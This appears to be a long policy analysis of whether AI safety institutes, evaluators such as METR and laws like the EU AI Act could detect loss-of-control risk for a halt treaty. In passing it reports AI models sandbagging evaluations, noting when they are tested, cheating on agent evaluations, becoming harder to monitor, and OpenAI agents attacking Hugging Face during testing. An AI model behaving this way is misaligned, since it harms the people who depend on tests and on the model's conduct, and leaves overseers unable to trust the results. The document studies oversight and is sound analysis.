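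The institute has not tried to be that kind of judge. The government's announcement of the institute's trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the report is not meant to recommend policy. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers developers its expertise and says it does not want to impose requirements on them. It also warns there that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. Testing a finished model shortly before release, which is how the institutes built their reputation, could therefore come too late.

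### Money, staff and computing power

The US institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July, puts US funding at about $15 million for the year, because it counts half of a two-year $10 million loan, and UK funding at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

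Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. The US institute has talented staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But it is short of money and people, even though most of the leading laboratories are in the United States. One bill in Congress would raise its budget to $20 million, and a more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million.

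Private AI investment in the United States, which Chatham House puts at $110 billion, is about 11,000 times the US institute's annual appropriation. Testing a model costs far less than building one, but an institute still needs enough computing power to find the limits of what the model can do. Otherwise it will report that a model failed at a task when a tester with more computing power would have found that it could succeed. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which the UK institute shares with universities and other users, has about 5,400 specialised chips, while the largest company clusters have hundreds of thousands.

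Pay may be the harder problem. The UK institute has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service, and ordinary US federal salaries top out a little below $200,000. Senior researchers at the laboratories can earn several times as much. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is ten times the US institute's annual budget. Meta disputed his account.

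Some good researchers will take less money for public work, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has already hired from DeepMind. AISI says its technical team had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. So governments can build a serious testing body if they pay for one, but few outside Britain have done so on this scale.

### Relying on private evaluators

Governments could make up some of the difference by using private evaluators. METR has set itself a task very close to the one a treaty would require. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) sets out plans to assess the near-term risk of loss of control across the whole industry and to find better predictors of the abilities that could lead to it. METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, half of what Congress gives the US institute in a year. Funding this work would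 be a cheap way for a government to get results.

Private evaluators also have limits. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has "limited capacity", so it may measure a new model late or not at all. A treaty could not accept either for a model that might be the dangerous one. METR also depends on companies' consent. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

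The institutes are probably most useful as a second opinion. If METR and an institute test the same model separately and get similar results, other governments have more reason to believe both. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that METR's tasks run on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software, so the two tests would not be completely independent. Shared software makes results easier to reproduce, but a fault in it could mislead both teams in the same way.

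### How an institute could prove itself

The most convincing evidence that an institute can recognise approaching danger would be a record of predicting it. Before new models came out, the institute would publish the probability that at least one would pass a particular test by a particular date, such as a 70% chance that some model will complete every stage of RepliBench by June. Anyone could then score the forecast against the models' actual results.

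The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so an institute that could not average below 0.25 over many forecasts would have given no evidence that it can predict events.

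Forecasts have so far mostly underestimated AI progress. METR's original trend had the time horizon doubling every seven months, and CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows several leading models of 2025 reaching the predicted task lengths one to three months early. The gap has since widened. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the seven-month trend would give about seven hours by November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours that month, although on a harder set of tasks. In May 2026, AISI found that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends for autonomous cyber work.

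The same thing happened with oversight. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess whether AI systems would become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had anticipated. Forecasters can correct for a consistent bias once they notice it, but underestimating the pace of progress is the wrong bias for anyone responsible for a halt, because it delays the warning.

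Governments could repeat the sandbagging game as a regular examination to test whether each institute can spot a model that is hiding something, which forecasts of test scores would not settle. An outside team would plant dangerous tendencies in some models, leave others harmless, and ask each institute to tell them apart. Because the team would know the right answers, it could count both missed dangers and false alarms. It would have to plant new tendencies every time, and the results would still be weaker evidence of whether an institute could spot bad tendencies that nobody had planted in a frontier model.

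Both kinds of record could be built quickly. If the time horizon keeps doubling every three or four months, most forecasts could be checked by the following season. An institute that published ten forecasts a quarter would have a record of about forty within a little over a year. That is enough to distinguish good forecasters from poor ones, though not from very good ones.

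## Whether the institutes would see the models that matter

Good testers are of little use without access to the right models. The institutes have mostly examined models shortly before release, but a company can use a new model internally for months before that. It may never release some models, because they are too dangerous to sell or more valuable for its own research than as products.

People drafting a halt treaty should worry most about models that AI companies run internally. A company can give such a model far more computing power than a customer would pay for, and the model may be able to edit the code that trains its successor. It can also harm outsiders while running inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

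Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast the field is moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's internal models refute the argument that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could still make that argument. An institute that saw only finished products could therefore have missed the acceleration that now alarms the companies.

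### What each level of access reveals

Black-box access lets an examiner send a model inputs and read its answers, much as a customer does. This is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but it is a poor way to show that a model can't, because a refusal may come from a safeguard rather than a lack of ability. Examiners can partly solve this by asking for a version without the safeguards, and JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that the US institute may receive such versions.

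Grey-box access also lets an examiner see some of what happens between question and answer, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or its "chain of thought", the working notes a reasoning model writes before it replies. Companies often show customers only a summary of these notes. For the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw notes. In such notes, an examiner might find a model writing that it is probably being tested and should behave well, which its answer alone would not reveal. The notes are useful for this only while they reflect the model's real reasoning.

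White-box access lets evaluators inspect a model's inner workings and usually train it further, which is a good way to uncover sandbagging. In the UK institute's 2025 game, training on a single correct example restored the abilities that the sandbagging models had hidden. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. This matters less for a halt decision, because a dangerous ability is a concern whether or not the model was hiding it.

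Even full access to a model would not show how its maker uses it. An examiner who wants to know how much of the company's research AI does, or whether anyone would notice a model copying itself, needs to see the company's records and monitoring systems and talk to its staff. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of its model Claude and looking for a way to launch a rogue AI deployment within the company.

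### Access by agreement

The British and American institutes both rely on voluntary agreements. The US institute signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials described them as renegotiated Biden-era agreements, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). They cover pre-release tests for national security risks, some in classified settings (AI Law Wiki, 2026). JBizNews lists autonomous capabilities among the subjects, so the agreements at least partly cover loss of control.

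In June 2026 President Trump opened a second route, which the security agencies run. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required them to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

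For a halt, the order covers too few risks and its testing comes too late. The tests concern hacking, only one of the abilities a runaway model would need. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they never begin for a model that its maker keeps for internal use. A developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered, but does not have to. Companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking itself (Breaking Defense, 2026), but without a developer's help the agency can presumably test only models already in use outside the company.

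Other governments would also struggle to rely on the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres check the tests, which would take some extra time. This could reassure American officials, but a foreign government would still have to accept a finding based on tests it could not read.

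The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies three days later, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). If a company announces that it has followed the framework, outsiders cannot tell what anyone tested.

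The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September goes further in that its controls are supposed to apply during training as well as after release. But it creates no legal duty, although Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding.

### What the law compels

The European Union has stronger powers than Britain or the United States. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if these are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can do so through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up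 to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start using these powers on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the European market before August 2025 comply with the Act. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control, which is highly relevant to a halt treaty, among the systemic risks companies should assess.

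The powers cover unreleased models less well. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and one of its recitals suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may fall outside it. Companies must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AI Office should at least know that the model exists. Lawyers could dispute what the office may then demand to see. Article 93 mainly controls access to the European market, so a company could withdraw its model from Europe and continue training the next one in the United States.

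California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, by default every three months. Catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But officials receive the company's own summary and have no right to test the model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which large developers can easily afford, since the law counts only companies with over $500 million in revenue as large.

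New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows much the same pattern. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That would be fast enough to alert a deciding authority after something went wrong. Neither state law lets an official stop a training run or enter a laboratory to look for problems before an incident.

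### Proposals to make access compulsory

Some of the companies that would have to give the institutes access to their models have asked for stricter rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes compulsory testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The requirement would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. At least one independent evaluator would review each company's tests and risk reports, which would cover biological and cyber risks, loss of control and automated research. The government could block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with repeated violations.

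In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Either a government agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. The comparison doesn't fit unreleased models, because they may be dangerous even in their maker's data centre, unlike an aircraft in its hangar. Amodei accepts that stronger measures might be necessary, perhaps soon, but does not yet propose them.

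By November Amodei was proposing controls on training. The plan in his second essay on pacing would require "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and would let the government block risky training runs. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. This wait could be as useful to examiners as access to the company, because it would give them time with a finished model before it starts doing research. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

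Critics see self-interest in these plans. In September, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture against the November plan. The worry is reasonable, because compliance costs burden small companies more and a limit on everyone's speed could preserve the leader's position.

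Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of capture. The June proposal exempts small companies, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism in officials' use of their powers. A compulsory wait would also bind whichever company had the strongest model, which at the end of 2026 could well be Anthropic. The charge of capture seems fairly strong against speed limits, because their details could favour one company over another, but weak against public examiners' access. If the industry should not police itself, examiners need a right to enter laboratories without an invitation.

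### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far of what such a visit can yield. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly six months of one person's work, and even the US institute could spare the staff for it. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. It took no payment, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that companies give it model access and free usage.

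METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered that factor to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

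Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. The difference is small, but it could decide whether a company has crossed a threshold of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had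 met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

METR had been able to do less with written reports. In May it judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse (METR, 2026). Reviewers can show that a report's argument is weak by reading it, but they need the underlying data to produce a better estimate.

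Even on this visit, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The company also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and it used this right to redact most of the key evidence. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which someone deciding on a halt would badly want.

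METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. This safeguard is worth copying because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which makes it poorly placed to judge them. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. An institute with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to soften its criticism.

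The redactions were one source of doubt. Another was that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. With access, researchers could ask the right question, but the answer could still be anywhere from slightly faster to three times as fast.

### Military projects, trade secrets and foreign examiners

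Governments are least likely to open military projects to inspection. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and a country's armed forces would be very unlikely to show their best model to a rival's inspectors. The country's own institute might have staff with the necessary clearances, but no other country could check what they reported.

The chemical weapons treaty offers a partial precedent. Its "managed access" rules let a country cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers during an inspection, but the country must try to show by other means that what it has hidden has no banned purpose. Inspectors at a military data centre could similarly count chips and measure electricity use without seeing any model. This would detect a large training run but would not show what the model can do, and a small amount of further training can turn a civilian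 model into a military one. A halt treaty could let governments choose between allowing examiners to test a project and keeping it below a much lower compute limit.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, as long as a treaty separates the right to see evidence from the right to publish it. Anthropic said it redacted details because they could accelerate competitors, which is a good reason to keep them out of a public report but not to withhold them from the authority that decides whether to trigger a halt. Examiners can work on the company's premises and leave without copies. American officials who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year, so companies already have some protection when they deal with the US institute. International inspectors usually have legal immunity, so companies would want other remedies, such as dismissal of the inspector and a claim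 for damages against the inspectorate.

The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic already let the UK institute test their models. Such cooperation is much harder between rivals, and no company named in the US agreements is Chinese. American export law is another obstacle, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it and require a licence. Congress would probably have to write an exception for treaty examiners.

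As a possible compromise, a foreign institute could write tests that the developer has never seen, and the home institute could run them while foreign observers watch. The observers could read the transcripts without getting access to the weights. They would still have to trust that the model being tested was the company's best one. Checking that would require records of which training runs used the company's chips, so model testing and compute monitoring have to be used together.

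### When a developer refuses

A developer might refuse access because its model is dangerous, because it fears leaks, or because it finds the demand excessive. The more common the innocent reasons are, the less a refusal should worry a deciding authority. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular unreleased model is close to escaping control. If makers of dangerous models would refuse 60% of the time and makers of safe ones 20%, a refusal raises that chance to 25%. If makers of safe models would refuse 50% of the time, a refusal raises it only to about 12%. Good protection for secrets therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of danger, because developers have less reason to fear leaks.

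International judges have been cautious about drawing conclusions from secrecy. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the area. But when Britain withheld naval orders as secret, the judges drew no conclusion from its refusal. If negotiators want a refusal to disclose information to count as evidence against a state, the treaty should therefore say how.

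Sport has a stricter rule. An athlete who refuses a drug test without a compelling reason commits a violation, and the usual ban is as long as for deliberate doping. If it were shorter, guilty athletes would have a reason to refuse. By the same reasoning, a developer that refuses examination should have to stop the training run or internal use until it admits examiners. Refusing would then be at least as bad for the developer as a bad result, and nobody would have to prove that its model was dangerous.

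One refusal should not trigger a halt for everyone, because a company or government that had fallen behind could then stop its rivals by refusing access. A refusal should count towards a general determination only alongside other evidence, such as a leap in a company's published results or a report from one of its employees. Several refusals at once by the leading developers would be much more serious, because the deciding authority could no longer judge how close the most advanced models were to the trigger.

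Outright refusals may be rare. A company is more likely to send a slightly older model, allow three days for a test that needs three weeks, or withdraw one item from an agreed list, as Anthropic did with the check on its computing power. For the treaty to count these as refusals, negotiators would have to specify what examiners must see and by when. A company that missed the deadline would have to pause, whatever its reasons.

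## Whether the institutes are independent of their own governments

An institute with skilled testers and full access to a model could still warn nobody, because its government controls what it may publish. All the AI safety institutes answer to a government in some way, and the leading AI countries would lose a lot of money and perhaps a military advantage in a halt. The American institute's turbulent experience since 2025 is the best available evidence of how much independence treaty members could expect from the institutes.

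### New names and new duties

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had called for less AI regulation, and neither Britain nor the United States had signed the summit's declaration. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the renamed institute would stop working on societal issues such as bias and disinformation.

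Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit. The government's 2023 founding paper had made it one of four testing priorities, along with misuse, harm to society and the security of AI systems. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) describes tests covering hacking, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards, and the institute still works on all of these. Its December 2025 trends report found that models were getting better at evading human control, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The British change did little harm to the work a halt treaty would need. But ministers dropped part of the institute's remit without a vote in Parliament, and they could drop another part the same way.

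The American institute faced a bigger threat that February, when news outlets reported a plan to fire up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees at NIST, its parent agency. The plan targeted employees still on probation, and Meyer pointed out that this included most of the institute's staff because it was so new. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and that these would no longer limit innovators.

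The American mandate changed much more than the British one. In 2023 the Commerce Department asked the institute to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study emerging risks. Its current duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still include voluntary standards and testing agreements with companies. They now also include comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and making sure the United States dominates international standards.

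Loss of control does not appear among these duties. Evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These are only examples, and the 2026 testing agreements do cover autonomous capabilities. But a treaty has to catch loss of control before anyone has fully demonstrated it, so "demonstrable" is a poor criterion for this risk. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control fits only loosely under secure deployment.

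The staff have kept doing some relevant work anyway. They have written about models that cheat on agent evaluations, and NIST's late 2026 announcements include a document on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

One of the institute's current duties conflicts directly with a halt treaty. The institute must represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An order to stop a training run in California, based partly on foreign officials' votes, would be among the most burdensome regulations an American company could face. The Commerce Department would have to remove or narrow this duty before the institute could credibly apply such a treaty. The department could do this without Congress because the duty is not written into law.

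The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, the last of the three bodies to do so in ten months. The American institute's latest name, CAISSI, is weaker evidence about its work because it resulted from a change across the whole executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that President Trump had ordered the branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

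### The American institute in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute. The White House removed Burns four days later, according to Transformer. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

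The dispute with Anthropic is a more convincing explanation than a general concern about conflicts of interest. The reported objection concerned only Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI. There is a respectable argument against letting a former Anthropic employee judge Anthropic's models, but Burns could have stood aside from those cases.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In June, administration officials told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out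 cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

The worry was reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers can help attackers as well as defenders. But officials could have removed the dangerous details and let the institute publish the rest. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took roughly this view in a letter. He agreed that the government had to protect critical systems, but asked it to let the institute publish "to the extent possible", partly because the institute's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

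The institute did continue to publish reports on Chinese models. In July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model that anyone can download. The assessment rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and found that its safeguards would let it help write software for attacking computers. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model, came out the same month. ABC News's report in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore overstated.

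The difference may have an innocent explanation. Nobody can withdraw a Chinese model that people have already downloaded, so a public warning is one of the few useful responses, whereas the institute often tests American models in confidence before release. But Chinese officials would still see an American institute that publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models while its government holds back reports on American ones. If the institute later cleared an American training run, they would have little reason to believe it.

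The institute also had little influence over the biggest American decision about AI that June, the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The institute appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. It came out of a contest between people close to the president, including Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles does not usually deal with AI policy day to day but was receptive to the Treasury Secretary's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls by the end of the month after saying he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже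 пішов у відставку*.

Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the institute, according to a Commerce spokesperson cited in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026). *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason, so the resignation is weak evidence of political pressure. The institute still had no permanent head in November.

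Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned in October to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to oversee than a formal transfer, because there may be no written order setting out what the White House can ask for or change.

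### Whether closeness to the president helps

A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the institute's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Others quoted by ABC News think the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

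The June export controls support the administration's case to some extent. The institute was part of an agency within a department, at a distance from the White House, and the people who made the decision hardly used its work. The British experience also suggests that closeness can bring influence. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer finds that the institute has more sway across government than its American counterpart. The UK institute still publishes, and has even disclosed its own agents' misbehaviour on the live internet.

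But the American institute's senior staff would now report to Cairncross, who helped order the pause in publication. The British institute has so far had both access to the prime minister and freedom to publish, while the American institute gained similar access just after losing much of its freedom to publish.

How much independence matters depends on the treaty. If scientists only advise and governments decide, an institute close to the president is useful because someone with the power to order a halt will hear its warnings sooner. If the institute itself decides, other governments have to believe that it would rule against its own president's wishes, which would be hard to believe of officials who work in the White House.

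### Pressure to stay silent and pressure to raise an alarm

A government that dislikes a company might want its institute to exaggerate the dangers of that company's models, though people worry more about governments hiding dangers. The White House had a public quarrel with Anthropic and the legal means to restrict its products. There is no evidence that anyone pressed the institute to exaggerate what Mythos could do. Officials later acted against similar capabilities in an OpenAI model, which suggests that the danger was more than a pretext. But a future government might be less scrupulous and use a respected institute's finding to justify restricting a company for political reasons.

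Whether a government is more likely to press its institute for a false alarm or for silence depends partly on the treaty's design. Under the provisions proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, a finding pauses one model, so a government could use it to punish one company while favoured rivals carried on. A general halt would work poorly for this purpose in the United States, because a false alarm about Anthropic would also stop OpenAI and Google. A leading country would mainly be tempted to keep its institute silent. A country far behind might prefer a false alarm, since it would lose less from a halt than the leaders would, and the halt would stop them pulling further ahead.

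False alarms are easier to expose than withheld warnings, because an institute that raises an alarm has to show some evidence. Suppose an institute condemns one company's model for copying itself in 15% of trials but clears a rival's model that did so in 14%. If the tests were the same, outsiders could reasonably ask why the institute treated the models differently when random variation could easily explain the gap. A treaty could require institutes to run the same tests on all comparable models and let a second institute repeat any test that led to a pause.

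If a government silences its institute, outsiders have much less to examine than if the institute raises a politically motivated alarm. A treaty could address this by setting dates on which each institute must report, even if it has found nothing. Letting any single institute raise an alarm would also make silence harder to impose, but it would make politically motivated alarms easier. Negotiators could let one institute start an investigation on its own but require more support for a pause.

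### What the law protects

Political leaders can influence an institute most easily when no law defines its job. The US and UK institutes both lack such a law. The EU AI Office has firmer legal duties, but it is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry.

| Body | Legal basis | Choice of head | Money and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | Created by the Commerce Department; no law of its own | Commerce Department, though the White House can intervene | Congress votes the money; the administration controls publication |
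| UK institute | Part of the science and technology ministry; no law of its own | The ministry, under civil service rules | The ministry controls both |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024, with duties under the AI Act | European Commission | The EU budget pays; the Commission controls publication |
| Japan's institute | Government decision; sits inside a public IT agency | Through the agency, whose own head a minister appoints | Ministries fund the agency and set its goals |

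The American institute's testing agreements depend on the administration in power. Officials renegotiated them to match the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In May, the Commerce Department removed the details of three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

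When Transformer reported in July 2026, Congress had not written the institute's responsibilities into law. The House Science Committee had just marked up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write them into law and order a study of moving the institute out of NIST. A more ambitious draft would put the institute in charge of licensing private auditors. Some lawmakers have considered moving it from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War Department, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth. A different department might give safety higher priority, but its secretary would still work for the president.

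In Britain, the technology secretary promised in 2024 to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Ministers later postponed the bill, and the institute still had no direct regulatory powers in July 2026. Its staff have some general protection under a 2010 law that requires officials to recruit civil servants on merit, so a British minister would find it harder to remove a director because of where the director used to work.

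Britain's access to models for testing is also tied to its other interests. The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with the institute, which AISI describes as parts of broader memoranda. A ministry that wants a company's investment as well as access to its models may hesitate to publish a finding that would anger the company.

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not take instructions from anyone in their work for the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, but it cannot stop the experts from sending one. A treaty could usefully give a similar right to a panel that the institute's own government did not appoint.

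### Safeguards a treaty could demand

A fixed term for the head of each institute is the most familiar safeguard, and probably the weakest. The 24 members of the National Science Board, which oversees a large American research agency, serve six-year terms. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Trump administration fired members in April 2026, before their terms ended. The closest parallel to an unwelcome AI finding is a weak jobs report in August 2025. Hours after its release, Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who was about a year and a half into a four-year term.

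More encouragingly, the bureau's career staff published the following month's report on schedule, and its figures were weak as well. The staff compile the figures without the commissioner, who sees them only once they are finished. An AI safety institute could work the same way, with technical staff completing and signing a finding before any political appointee reads it. This arrangement would not have saved Burns's job, but it would have made the departure matter less.

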